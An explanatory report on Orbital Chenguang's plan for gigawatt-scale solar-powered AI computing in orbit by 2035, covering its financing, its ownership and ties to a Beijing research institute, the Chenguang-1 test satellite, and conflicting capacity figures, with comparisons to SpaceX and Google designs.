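# Orbital Chenguang's plan for gigawatt-scale AI computing in orbit by 2035

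## What was announced in April 2026, and what an orbital data center is

Orbital Chenguang is a Beijing startup that plans to build solar-powered AI data centers in low Earth orbit. Its full name is Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology Co., Ltd. (北京轨道辰光科技有限公司). The Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology, a research body, incubated the company and controls it, and Zhang Shancong heads both. On April 20, 2026, the company announced that it had sold shares to a group of investors and obtained 57.7 billion yuan (about $8.4 billion) in credit lines from banks. The money is for a plan that the institute and Beijing's science and technology commission had made public five months earlier, to have a computing system in orbit by 2035 that can draw more than one gigawatt of electrical power.

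The company raised money by selling shares but did not publish the amount. The large published figure is for loans that banks have only said they would consider or be willing to make. China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed* names eight investors, including Haisong Capital and Cathay Capital, and twelve banks behind the credit lines, including the Bank of China, the Agricultural Bank of China and the Bank of Hangzhou. Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报), in *太空算力真火，创企3个月融资已3轮*, describes a mixture of letters of intent and strategic credit agreements, which set a ceiling for possible loans. Jones (2026), in *China backs orbital data center startup with $8.4 billion in credit lines*, uses the banking term, but Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) calls them "financing commitments", which is more than the Chinese wording supports.

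The gigawatt figure comes from the earlier plan. Xinhua's *Beijing to build space data center 700-800 km above Earth* (2025) reported a "large-scale centralized system" with a capacity "exceeding the gigawatt level". Accounts differ on whether that capacity is for the whole system or for each of several data centers.

### How an orbital data center works

An orbital data center is a group of servers on satellites. The servers run on solar power, radiate their heat into space, and exchange data with the ground by radio or laser. The Beijing plan divides the system into three parts: the computing satellites, a relay network that carries data to and from them, and a control system on the ground.

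Suppose someone in Shanghai asks a chatbot to shorten a letter. The request travels over the internet to the operator's control center, where software assigns it to a server in orbit, and a ground station transmits the text. A satellite at 750 kilometers circles the Earth in about 100 minutes and stays above any one ground station's horizon for at most 15 minutes, so much of the time the station has no direct link to the right satellite and relay satellites have to pass the text along. The server already has the language model in memory. It runs the letter through the model and sends the shorter version back by the same kind of route.

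Other Chinese operators already run computing in orbit on a small scale. GuoXing Aerospace, in Chengdu, ran the language model Qwen3 on one of its satellites. Questions were sent from Earth, and answers reached ground stations within two minutes, according to China Daily (2026). The Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications runs a more routine service. According to Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026), the university's cloud uses 16 satellites and seven ground stations, and automates every step from a user's submission to the delivery of results. More than 100 users have tried it.

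The letter from Shanghai is an example of what Chinese planners call "ground data, space computing" (地数天算). They distinguish it from "space data, space computing" (天数天算), in which servers in orbit process what satellites observe. An Earth-observation satellite normally takes pictures and waits to send them to computers on the ground for analysis. This can take hours, compared with a few minutes when a computer on the satellite picks out the important parts first, according to the People's Daily (人民日报) article *太空算力，将数据中心搬上天* (2026). For a forest fire or a flood, the time saved is worth paying for even if computing costs more in orbit. A chatbot user gains nothing comparable, so orbital servers doing that work have to match ordinary ones on price and quality.

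Solar cells power the chips, which turn nearly all of the electricity into heat. On the ground, fans or water would carry that heat away. A satellite in a vacuum has no air to do this, so it must move the heat through pipes or conducting sheets to a radiator, a panel that gives it off as infrared light. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026), in *让算力在太空跑起来？*, reports a calculation by a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The team estimated that a square meter of radiator at 40 to 50 degrees Celsius sheds about 400 to 500 watts, and that a 10-kilowatt computing node may need about 25 square meters.

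Chenguang-1, the company's first test satellite, carries hardware for each of these steps. Beijing Daily (北京日报), in *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证* (2026), lists solar cells for concentrated sunlight, a server with eight accelerator cards (circuit boards with chips for AI calculations), a flexible graphene radiator panel, and a laser communication terminal. Cheng Bin, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that one such server can run commonly used models and hold a fluent conversation, but that it has far fewer cards than the thousands or tens of thousands in a data center on the ground.

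### The dawn-dusk orbit

The plan puts the data centers in a dawn-dusk orbit, 700 to 800 kilometers up. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a fully lit disk, with sunrise or sunset everywhere along its rim. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit travels just outside that rim, passing near both poles. It rarely enters the Earth's shadow, which lies behind the disk. A satellite at the same height that crossed the middle of the night side would spend about a third of each orbit in the dark and would need enough battery capacity to keep running during that time.

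As the Earth moves around the Sun, the plane of the orbit has to turn by about one degree a day to stay at the same angle to the Sun. This takes no fuel because the Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and at the right combination of height and tilt, the bulge's extra pull turns the orbit at that rate.

### Watts and computing speed

A watt measures how fast a machine uses energy, and a gigawatt is a billion watts. China's data centers used 196 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the People's Daily, which works out to an average draw of about 22 gigawatts. A one-gigawatt data center in orbit, running all the time, would draw about 4.5% as much.

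Power capacity determines how large the solar arrays and radiators have to be, but not how much computing gets done, because a newer chip can perform more operations with the same electricity. Engineers measure computing speed in operations per second. One TOPS is a trillion operations per second, one POPS is a quadrillion, and one PFLOPS is a quadrillion floating-point operations per second. Chinese newspapers often shorten PFLOPS to "P".

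Computing speeds are comparable only when they are measured at the same numerical precision. Chenguang-1 has a maximum power of 6 kilowatts and a speed of 25,000 TOPS, or 25 POPS, according to Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), in *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线运行 北京面向全国开放卫星在轨算力* (2026). That speed is for INT4, arithmetic on four-bit whole numbers, which can take only sixteen values. The same chips would be much slower with the more precise numbers that developers generally use to train a model. Reports on the Beijing plan mix up POPS and PFLOPS. Shanghai Securities News gives the first-stage target as 1,000 POPS, while Tang (2025), in *Beijing Institute to Build China's First Space Computing Center*, gives it as 1,000 PFLOPS, which could be considerably harder to reach.

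### Zhang Shancong's case for computing in orbit

Zhang made his case at the November 2025 meeting where the plan was presented, and in the press around it. The summary below puts his argument in order and adds one step that the system's design implies but his published remarks don't state.

1. Data centers on the ground are running into limits. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Institute to build space data centers*, quote Zhang on "heavy land use, soaring energy consumption and limits on atmospheric cooling".
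2. A dawn-dusk orbit gives nearly continuous sunlight. No night or cloud interrupts the supply, and Communication World's *Is it trustworthy to use large-scale AI computing power in space?* (2025) repeats the common estimate that solar panels there can be up to eight times as productive as on the ground.
3. Space takes away heat by radiation. The institute points to surroundings at about minus 270 degrees Celsius and to cooling that consumes no water.
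4. Rockets can launch the hardware, and operators can assemble it in orbit and keep it running. Zhang regards Chenguang-1 as a standard module and expects many such modules to dock with one another until they form a gigawatt-scale center.
5. Data can travel up and down fast enough. This is the implied step: the plan gives one of its three subsystems to relaying data, and the system is of little use to people on the ground unless the relay works.

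The argument's conclusion is that computing in orbit can compete with computing on the ground and eventually be used to train and run the most advanced AI models.

Later sections test each of these premises. Even if all five are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Together they would mean that an orbital data center can be built and would work, but it could still cost several times as much as a building full of servers in Inner Mongolia. Orbital Chenguang in effect concedes this, since its plan lists costs comparable to those on the ground as a goal for 2028 to 2030.

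Sources outside the company support the first premise. *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a policy institute at the University of Virginia, lists scarce power, grid connection delays, and rising demand for land and water among the constraints on ground data centers. The International Energy Agency expects data centers worldwide to use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024.

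Chinese officials also cite international competition, which is not part of Zhang's argument. Orbits and radio frequencies are limited, and Zhao Ce of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told the People's Daily that space computing has become a key field of technological rivalry between major powers. A government that believes this might pay for orbital computing before it can compete on cost, or even if it never does.

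### Timeline, December 2024 to November 2026

- **December 2024:** Orbital Chenguang is founded in Beijing.
- **June 2025:** The Astro-future Institute raises at least 140 million yuan, by the account in China in Space's *Potential Space Data Centers Attracts Interest From State and Commercial Enterprises*.
- **November 27, 2025:** The institute and Beijing's science and technology commission present the gigawatt plan and launch a consortium of 24 companies and research bodies.
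- **April 20, 2026:** Orbital Chenguang announces its share sale and the 57.7 billion yuan of credit lines.
- **Late May 2026:** Four Beijing investment funds put money into the company.
- **June 2026:** The company announces its third round in three months, with Baidu's venture fund among the investors.
- **July 24, 2026:** Chenguang-1 reaches orbit after a launch at 7:33 in the morning from northwest China.
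- **November 27, 2026:** Chenguang-1 moves from testing to experimental service for outside users, as Yicai (第一财经) reports in *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线* (2026), and the consortium grows to 54 members.

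## The company, its leaders and the state bodies behind it

Orbital Chenguang is a startup in its age and funding, but less so in who directs it. It was about nineteen months old when its first satellite reached orbit, and venture funds have bought shares in it in several rounds. Startup founders usually choose what to build and answer mainly to their investors. Orbital Chenguang, however, is controlled by the Astro-future Institute, which wrote the plan the company is to carry out, and Beijing's city government promotes that plan.

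### Registration and shareholders

The company's registered capital rose from about 9.54 million yuan to about 10.02 million (roughly $1.5 million) in June 2026, according to business database records reported by JRJ (金融界) in *百度旗下基金等入股太空算力公司轨道辰光* (2026). The activities it is registered to carry out include integrating satellite systems, making satellite communication terminals, processing remote-sensing data and making cloud computing equipment, though it does not necessarily do these things yet.

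Ten million yuan of registered capital is very little for a space company, but registered capital is closer to the face value of a company's shares than to the amount of money it has. In the round signed in spring 2026, investors agreed to pay 170 million yuan, of which only 1.35 million counted as registered capital. The rest went into a reserve that also belongs to the company. Registered capital is more useful for working out each shareholder's stake.

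The fullest account of that comes from the company's largest outside shareholder, Shanghai Shunhao New Materials Technology. Shunhao makes packaging paper, prints packaging and processes industrial hemp. Because it is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, it has to disclose its dealings with Orbital Chenguang. Its April 4 filing, *关于放弃参股公司优先认缴出资权暨关联交易的进展公告* (2026), lists Orbital Chenguang's shareholders. The first column of figures below comes from that list. The second is calculated from the registered capital in June. It assumes that no earlier shareholder bought or sold shares, and that four Beijing investment funds accounted for the whole increase in capital between the April filing and the June round.

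| Shareholders | April 2026 | End of June 2026 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Three entities on the founders' side | 53.7% | 49.9% |
| Shunhao and two partnerships linked to it | 30.3% | 28.1% |
| Lenovo venture fund | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Other investors in the spring round | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| Four Beijing funds (May) | – | 2.4% |
| Baidu's venture fund and others (June) | – | 4.8% |

Shunhao itself held 23.8% in April. Two investment partnerships hold the other 6.5% in its row. Shunhao's co-president represents the managing partner of one, according to Shanghai Shunhao's *Progress Announcement on Capital Increase and Related Transactions* (2026), and Shunhao classes the other as a related party.

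### How the institute controls the company

The Astro-future Institute is not on the list of shareholders, yet Shanghai Securities News calls it the company's "actual controller" (实控人). In Chinese company law, an actual controller is a person or body that can direct what a company does through investment, agreements or other arrangements. It can hold its shares through other companies and may own less than half.

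The institute almost certainly holds its stake through one or more of the three entities on the founders' side. The largest is a company, Xingkong Chuangxin (星空创新), with 25.8% in April, and the others are limited partnerships, Xinggui Chuanghe (星轨创合) with 21.5% and Xingyan Chuanghe (星研创合) with 6.4%. The investment agreement groups all three with the founders as guarantors, separately from the investors, and one clause refers to shares that the institute holds indirectly. Judging only by its name, which starts with the same two characters as the institute's Chinese nickname, 星空院, Xingkong Chuangxin looks like the institute's holding company, but the April filing doesn't show whether it is.

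If the guess is right and the institute has no other stake, it owns only about a quarter of the company, and its control depends on how the two partnerships vote. In a limited partnership, the general partner makes the decisions even if other people put in nearly all the money. The general partners of Xinggui Chuanghe and Xingyan Chuanghe, whom Shunhao's filing doesn't name, could therefore be as important as the institute.

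The founders' side has probably fallen just below half since June. This makes little practical difference unless the other shareholders all vote together. By default, Chinese law requires two thirds of the votes to change a company's articles or increase its capital, so the founders' side already needed some investors' support for those decisions before the latest rounds.

### Zhang Shancong and Zhang Zheyu

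Zhang Shancong, who heads the institute, is also the company's founder, chairman and chief scientist, and one of Shunhao's six directors. On January 13, 2026, the other five directors voted in favor of putting another 75 million yuan into Orbital Chenguang. Zhang recused himself because of his interest in the deal, according to the board's *第六届董事会第十二次会议决议公告* (2026).

The same man leads the institute that wrote the plan and the company that is to build it, and sits on the board of the company's largest outside investor. Stepping aside dealt with the conflict of interest in that one vote. Neither Shunhao's filings nor the press coverage of the project describes how the institute and the company deal with conflicts between themselves, such as which of them owns a new cooling technology or who pays for a test satellite.

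Beijing News (新京报) reported in *算力上天、火箭成列、卫星出海* (2026) that Zhang Zheyu is the company's chief executive and the institute's deputy head. Zhang Zheyu is also the company's legal representative, the person whose signature can bind it. The investment agreement names the two Zhangs as the founding shareholders. The company's top two people are also the head and deputy head of the institute.

The filings and newspaper articles give both founders' current posts but not their earlier careers, so they don't show whether either has run a large spacecraft project before. They also don't give the number of employees or name the engineers in charge of power, cooling, chips or in-orbit assembly. This missing information may not matter much for a company that has flown one test satellite, since it can buy most of the skills it needs. It matters more for a gigawatt-scale system, because no supplier has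 ever built one.

### The consortium and who builds what

The project seems to be older than the company. Beijing News puts the time from Chenguang-1's approval to its launch at two years, which would place the approval around mid-2024, some months before Orbital Chenguang existed. The institute presumably began the work and then set up a company to commercialize it. Shanghai Securities News describes Orbital Chenguang as the first industrial project from the institute's incubator.

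Sources differ on who designed the satellite. Fu Yifei (付毅飞, 2026), in *力箭一号“一箭5星”发射成功*, credits the company with the overall design. Beijing Daily credits the institute, which it says also leads research on technologies that the consortium's members all need. The same two people run both organizations, so the staff may not distinguish sharply between them.

Spacety (天仪空间), a satellite maker based in Changsha, built Chenguang-1 and counts it in its own series as Tianyi-48. According to Changsha Evening News (长沙晚报) in *长沙商业航天迈入“生态共赢”时代* (2026), another Changsha company, Lanyue Jidian (揽月机电), made the reaction wheels, which turn a satellite by spinning the other way. The Beijing Graphene Institute supplied the heat-shedding film. According to Beijing Daily, Jiguang Xingtong (极光星通) supplied the laser communication terminal, Yidong Yuhang (易动宇航) the electric thruster and Guoke Huanyu (国科环宇) the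 central electronics unit. CAS Space launched the satellite and four others into orbit on a Kinetica-1 rocket. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is working with the satellite's developers on getting AI models to run on different makes of chip, and Orbital Chenguang has an agreement with the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus to study energy management for larger data centers, as China in Space reported.

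Relying on suppliers is a sensible way to build a first satellite. Spacety had put 41 satellites into orbit by July 2026, including this one, and a new company would have needed years to get that experience. But a successful test satellite is stronger evidence of the suppliers' abilities, and of the institute's ability to coordinate them, than of Orbital Chenguang's own manufacturing capacity. The 2035 plan calls for mass production, and nobody has said which company's factories would do it.

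The consortium grew from 24 members to 54 late in its first year. Beijing Daily reported nearly 30 participants in July 2026, and Beijing News still used that figure on November 15, twelve days before the consortium announced the new total at the project's annual meeting. The new members signed up at the meeting, according to Shanghai Securities News in *算力上天再进一步！* (2026), which means much of the growth happened on one day. The growth shows that more companies want to be associated with the project, but not yet that they are working on it.

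The consortium's members now cover satellite manufacturing, launch services, tracking and control, and applications. Beijing News reported in *北京太空数据中心建设取得重大阶段性进展* (2026) that the original 24 have agreed on rules for working together. Joining a consortium is a much weaker commitment than investing in the company or signing a contract to supply it. Beijing News also wrote that the project can find more than 90% of its suppliers within Beijing. That may be true by number of suppliers, but the company that built the whole satellite is in Changsha, some 1,300 kilometers away.

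### Beijing's support

The city of Beijing acts mainly through its science and technology commission and the administration of Zhongguancun, its main high-tech zone. The two work as a single office, and their officials hold titles in both. Tang reported that when they presented the plan, deputy director Gong Weimi promised that the city would increase its support.

Some of that support has since arrived. In May 2026 four investment funds linked to the city and to Zhongguancun bought shares in the company. One specializes in artificial intelligence and another in commercial space and low-altitude aviation. In July the city approved a Beijing key laboratory for space-based computing, which opened in November and offered its first research projects, on power and cooling, to consortium members. By then orbital data centers were among the priorities in Beijing's 2026–2030 plan for becoming an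 international center of science and technology, according to Guo Lantao, another deputy director. Guo wants the consortium to create a local industry in which reusable rockets, computing satellites and AI applications provide business for one another.

A place in a five-year plan makes it easier to get grants, land and permits, but it doesn't set a budget. The officials at the November meeting did not say how much the city would spend. One of them, Cai Yongxiang, said the work so far was at the stage of test satellites, onboard power and heat control, and trial uses. Beijing News reported that companies in China and abroad are still exploring which technical route to take.

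The only available figure for earlier public funding, the 140 million yuan that the institute reportedly raised in June 2025, is doubtful. China in Space attributes the money to Lenovo and the Beijing government but does not say how much came from each. That month, Shunhao paid 110 million yuan for 19.3% of Orbital Chenguang, according to the investor profile *Shanghai Shunho New Materials Technology Co., Ltd*. Lenovo's venture fund is also a shareholder.

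Shunhao's filings allow a guess at the remaining 30 million yuan. One of the partnerships linked to Shunhao had 10 million yuan of capital, and before its second investment it held half as many shares as the Lenovo fund. If the partnership spent all its capital on those shares and the Lenovo fund paid the same price per share, the fund paid 20 million. The three payments then add up to exactly 140 million yuan. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the institute's reported funding came from the company's share sale, with little or none from the city. In that case, there is no published figure for how much public money the institute has received.

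The city of Beijing is also backing a separate space computing innovation center, which it approved in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Beijing Approves Space Computing Industry Innovation Center* (2026). The center's six research areas include heat-tolerant chips, satellite platforms, and AI models that run on limited power. It opened in the Haidian district on June 29 under what Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026) calls a "company + alliance" model. Its work overlaps considerably with the institute's.

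On July 24, the day Chenguang-1 launched, Orbital Chenguang and the innovation center both signed up to move into Beijing's "satellite town", an industrial park in Haidian. The institute signed a cooperation agreement with the park at the same event, according to Beijing Daily's *北京卫星小镇被“点亮”* (2026).

### Four plans that reports run together

There are at least four Chinese plans for gigawatt-scale computing in orbit, though news reports often describe them as one. Different groups are responsible for them and promise different things.

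Orbital Chenguang's own business plan is to launch computing satellites into a dawn-dusk orbit and sell customers access to them. The bank credit lines and share sales are part of this plan.

The gigawatt system, with its stages up to 2035, is the institute's plan. The profile of Shunhao calls Orbital Chenguang the "construction and operation operator" of that system, which is the clearest available statement of how the two plans fit together. However, Shunhao is an investor that gains if people believe this, and the profile doesn't mention a contract. The institute has also kept much of the technical work. It announced the satellite's test results, opened the satellite to outside users in November, and will develop the second test satellite with the consortium in 2027.

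Beijing's municipal program is broader. It includes the institute's plan, the key laboratory, the separate innovation center and the satellite town, and is meant to build up an industry in the city. The program could succeed without Orbital Chenguang. If another Beijing company had a better design, the city would have good reason to support it.

The fourth plan belongs to the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the state-owned contractor that builds most of China's large rockets. In January 2026 CASC proposed gigawatt-scale computing in space within the national five-year plan for 2026–2030, ahead of the institute's 2035 target. China in Space found it unclear whether CASC would build the data centers itself or coordinate commercial companies that do. Orbital Chenguang could become one of those companies or a competitor. CASC isn't among the shareholders named in Shunhao's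 filing or in reports of the later funding rounds, so its proposal isn't evidence that CASC backs the 2035 plan.

### How much of the company the state owns

Jones, writing for SpaceNews, sees Orbital Chenguang as a commercial part of a state-backed effort. The division of work supports this view. City officials announced the plan, an institute that works closely with them leads the research, and the company raises private money and is supposed to run the finished system.

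The ownership record gives less support to the view that the state controls the company. The four Beijing funds hold about 2.4% of it. Some of the other investors may have state owners, but all the investors that joined in the spring, May and June rounds, excluding the partnership linked to Shunhao, together own less than a fifth. A packaging manufacturer holds the largest outside stake. Whether the state controls the company therefore depends on what kind of body the institute is and who appoints its head, and neither the filings nor the press reports explain that.

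Zhongke Xingyun (中科星云), a company founded in November 2026 in the same business, has open state ownership. It is to build a space computing network with technology from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its registered capital is 1.5 billion yuan, about 150 times Orbital Chenguang's, but this comparison exaggerates the gap because so little of what Orbital Chenguang's investors paid counts as registered capital. Three investment vehicles tied to the city of Hefei together hold about 43% of the company, based on the stakes listed in *注册资本达15亿元，谁在切入“太空算力网”建设* (Ji Wenchao 冀文超, 2026). The other founding shareholders include a company owned by the central government and several owned by Anhui province. If Zhongke Xingyun runs short of money, its public owners will have a large investment to protect, while Beijing has much less at stake in Orbital Chenguang.

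The company's tie to the institute may not be permanent. The investors who signed the spring 2026 agreement worried that the institute's legal nature and its indirect shareholding could obstruct a future stock market listing. If that happens, the agreement requires the company and its founders to get the institute to fix the problem or sell its shares. A listing is one of the more plausible ways for the company to raise the money it needs.

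## What "more than one gigawatt" refers to

The gigawatt in the Beijing plan is most likely electrical power, and each of several data centers would draw about that much. "More than one gigawatt" would then be a minimum for the whole system, which would reach 16 gigawatts if the institute built every center it has mentioned. Accounts of the November 2025 meeting don't specify how many centers would be running by 2035, so the target for that year could be a single center.

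### The design

The summary in Shanghai Securities News is the closest to the planners' own text. It keeps the official phrasing and separates the published plan from Zhang Shancong's remarks about it. The plan is for a "centralized" (集中式) system in the dawn-dusk orbit. Its computing subsystem would consist of several data centers, each with about one gigawatt of power and room for about a million accelerator cards.

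In a centralized data center the cards sit close together, as they do in a building on the ground. This closeness matters most for training. When thousands of cards train one model, each computes its own portion, and then they all have to exchange results before any can continue. They repeat this many times, so slow connections leave expensive chips idle. Short cables are the simplest way to make the connections fast.

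The computing satellites would fly in constellations until 2030. After that, the builders would dock large numbers of them together to form big, centralized data centers. The gigawatt figure applies to those docked centers.

A center of that size also needs a relay network that can carry its traffic. This looks feasible for text. If each of a million cards generates 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a piece of a word and takes up about four bytes), the center would send down about 4 gigabytes, or 32 gigabits, every second. Upward traffic could be ten times as large if requests come with long documents attached.

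Chinese satellites have already reached useful speeds. In January 2026, a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences received 120 gigabits per second from the satellite AIRSAT-02 over a laser link to the ground, according to *中国正在把一座“数据中心”拆开送上太空* (Huxiu 虎嗅, 2026). The longest unbroken session lasted 108 seconds. Jiguang Xingtong, which supplied Chenguang-1's laser terminal, has run a link between two satellites at 400 gigabits per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese tech firms race to build AI computing capabilities in space*. A handful of such links could carry the text, if the operator had enough ground stations that some would have clear sky. Video would be harder to carry, because a million streams at 5 megabits per second each would fill more than forty links as fast as AIRSAT-02's.

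### The conflicting capacity figures

English-language accounts of the plan differ by a factor of 16, or by far more if we include a probable misprint. *Beijing space lab targets orbital data centers for AI era* (Seibo, 2025) adds another ambiguity by describing power that the satellites would "receive". The table compares the main versions.

| Account | What the institute would build | Power |
|---|---|---|
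| Shanghai Securities News | Several data centers | About 1 GW each, more than 1 GW in all |
| Xinhua, after Science and Technology Daily | One system with sub-centers | More than 1 GW in all |
| Yang and Wang | 16 data centers | About 16 GW in all |
| Seibo | 16 data centers | About 16 GW "received" |
| China in Space | 16 spacecraft linked by laser | Gigawatt-scale each |
| Xinhua, on Chinese tech firms | One data center | More than 1 GW, but "megawatt-scale" by 2035 |
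| Jones, for SpaceNews | Thousands of satellites (his inference) | Gigawatt-scale in all |

Most of these are consistent with each other. Sixteen centers of one gigawatt each would total 16 gigawatts, which is also "more than one gigawatt". Yang and Wang attribute the number 16 to the institute, so it probably comes from the planners, although the text in Shanghai Securities News has only "several".

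Jones's estimate of thousands of satellites doesn't contradict the sixteen centers either. He estimated the number of satellites to be launched, while the other accounts give the number of finished data centers, each of which would consist of many docked satellites. Between 1,000 and 10,000 satellites per gigawatt would mean 100 kilowatts to one megawatt per satellite. Chenguang-1 has a maximum of 6 kilowatts, and at that power a gigawatt would take nearly 170,000 satellites.

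"Megawatt-scale" is almost certainly an error for "gigawatt-scale". According to the same Xinhua article, the target is more than one gigawatt, and the finished center should have more computing capacity than all of China's existing ground data centers combined. A one-megawatt center could power about a thousand accelerator cards, a small cluster by today's standards.

The main uncertainty is how much of this the institute expects to finish by 2035. Zhang says that in the last stage, satellites will dock in orbit to form large-scale data centers, but the Chinese could also mean a single center because its nouns don't mark the plural. Sixteen centers would together draw about 70% as much electricity as all of China's data centers did in 2025. It seems fairer to judge the plan by one center of about a gigawatt, the least its wording allows, and to treat the other fifteen as a long-term ambition.

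### From sunlight to computing speed

Even for a single center, "one gigawatt" could refer to the power at different points along the path from the Sun to the chips. Solar cells turn only part of the sunlight into electricity. Some of that electricity is lost as heat in the wiring and voltage converters, some runs the pumps, radios, thrusters and other equipment that keep the satellite working, and the rest goes to the servers.

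The table below shows how much difference this makes. It assumes that the cells convert 30% of the sunlight into electricity and that 15% of that electricity never reaches the servers. Both numbers are round guesses, not figures from the plan.

| If "1 GW" means | Electricity generated | Power reaching the servers | Per card, for a million cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight collected | 0.30 GW | 0.26 GW | 0.26 kW |
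| Electricity generated | 1.00 GW | 0.85 GW | 0.85 kW |
| Power reaching the servers | 1.18 GW | 1.00 GW | 1.00 kW |

The number of cards helps rule out the first row. A gigawatt of electricity divided among a million cards leaves one kilowatt for each. That has to power the card and its share of the surrounding processors, memory and network switches, as well as the satellite's other equipment. Chenguang-1, which carries eight cards, has at most 0.75 kilowatts per card on the same basis. If the gigawatt were sunlight, each card in the finished center would have about 40% as much power as those already in orbit, which makes little sense for a center meant to train the most advanced models.

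One kilowatt per card is plausible but tight. The server version of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, which leaves 0.3 for everything else. Some newer chips draw more than a kilowatt alone, so a million of them would exceed one gigawatt. The institute may simply have assumed a kilowatt per card and divided. Xinhua reports "millions of cards" in each sub-center, but the phrase in Shanghai Securities News (百万卡级别) means "on the scale of a million cards". With one gigawatt, three million cards would get only a third of a kilowatt each.

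The last step is computing speed, which depends on the chips. Chenguang-1's 25 POPS at INT4 come to about 3.1 POPS per card. As a rule of thumb, a chip's speed halves each time the numbers it works with double in length, although the ratio varies between designs. Each card would therefore reach about 0.8 PFLOPS at FP16, a 16-bit format that developers often use for training. A million of these cards would reach roughly 780 EFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS).

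That estimate is for a gigawatt of 2026 hardware. Chips of the early 2030s should do much more computing with the same electricity, so computing speed could grow several times over without any change in the power target.

### Whether 400,000 PFLOPS would equal all of China's computing

The day after the plan came out, Tang reported that the constellation should reach 400,000 PFLOPS by 2030, as much as all of China's ground data centers had "at present". That comparison was wrong when he wrote it, because China had far more computing capacity than that in November 2025, and that capacity has grown quickly since.

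Huanqiu reported in *2025中国算力大会* (环球网, 2025) that Xiong Jijun, a vice minister of industry, put China's AI computing capacity at 788 EFLOPS at the end of June 2025. The claimed 400,000 PFLOPS (400 EFLOPS) is about half of that. The total was 1,590 EFLOPS at FP16 by the end of 2025, according to National Data Administration figures that Huanqiu also reported. At the time of the meeting, the orbital target was therefore somewhere between a quarter and a half of China's existing capacity on the ground.

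There are two official totals for the end of June 2026. Xinhua gave 2,185 EFLOPS at FP16, up 177% in a year, while the head of a national data institute gave 2,400, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Xiong's figure of 788 EFLOPS came without a stated precision, but a 177% increase from it gives almost exactly 2,185, so the two must be on the same basis. 400 EFLOPS is less than a fifth of either 2026 total, and about what China was adding every three and a half months.

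The planners may have compared their target with an outdated total, or with one measured at 32-bit precision, which gives a lower number for the same machines. Their own figure of 400,000 is also a problem, because it is probably not in PFLOPS.

The evidence for this is in the first-stage targets, which are 200 kilowatts and 1,000 POPS in the version closest to the planners, or 5 POPS per kilowatt. Chenguang-1 comes close to that at INT4, with about 4.2 POPS per kilowatt, but by the rule of thumb it would get only about 1 PFLOPS per kilowatt at FP16. The first-stage computing target therefore looks like an INT4 figure. Tang gives it in PFLOPS, and may well have changed the unit of the 2030 target in the same way.

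If so, the 2030 target is about 100 EFLOPS at FP16, less than 5% of the computing capacity China had in June 2026. Meeting it at Chenguang-1's efficiency would still take about 96 megawatts, or 16,000 satellites of the same size. If the target literally means 400,000 PFLOPS at FP16, it would take four times as many satellites.

Beijing had 82,000 PFLOPS of AI computing by the middle of 2026, according to Beijing Daily, so the orbital target is between slightly more than that total and five times as much. Shunhao's *关于股票交易异常波动的公告* (2026), a notice about a sudden rise in the company's share price, gives Guangdong province's targets as more than 1,000 EFLOPS at FP16 by 2028 and more than 2,500 by 2030. Even on the most generous reading, the orbital system would have 16% of Guangdong's target for the same year.

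Xinhua's article on Chinese tech firms makes a more defensible version of the claim, that the center finished by 2035 would surpass China's ground capacity as of late 2025. A gigawatt of cards like those on Chenguang-1 would provide about half of that capacity, and chips twice as efficient would make up the difference. But the 2025 figure will be ten years old by then, so the comparison doesn't mean that a large part of China's computing would take place in space.

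### Swarms and formations

SpaceX has chosen a very different design, with separate satellites that never dock. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial use of radio frequencies in the United States, authorized the company to launch up to one million of them under the name Starmind. The satellites are 70 to 75 meters long and will orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometers, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. SpaceX plans to link them by laser to one another and to its Starlink internet satellites.

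Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) gives the capacity of the full constellation as 120 gigawatts, with up to 100 million GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. Each satellite would therefore have about 120 kilowatts and up to 100 GPUs, so about 8,300 satellites would match one of the Beijing plan's centers. Each GPU would have at least 1.2 kilowatts available, slightly more than each card in the Beijing plan.

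The license requires SpaceX to launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the constellation by November 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). A tenth of the constellation would have a capacity of 12 gigawatts, so if SpaceX kept to this schedule, it would be far ahead of a single Chinese center in 2035. It is far from certain to do so. The FCC sets such deadlines to stop companies from holding on to frequencies they aren't using, and its approval is not evidence that SpaceX can build a million satellites or make money from them. SpaceX had launched none of the satellites by July 31, 2026 (newspace.im, 2026, *Space Data Center Constellations*).

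A swarm is well suited to answering users' questions. A satellite with 100 GPUs can hold a complete large language model and answer requests on its own. The operator can start selling computing after the first launch, and a failed satellite barely reduces total capacity. Training one very large model across the swarm would be much harder, because satellites hundreds of kilometers apart would have to exchange results constantly.

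Google's Project Suncatcher tries to get the speed of a centralized data center without joining the satellites together. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer, carrying Google's own AI chips. The satellites have to fly this close together because a laser beam spreads out as it travels. At short range the receiver catches more of the light, so each link can carry more data. In a laboratory, the team sent 1.6 terabits per second through a single pair of transceivers, according to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026).

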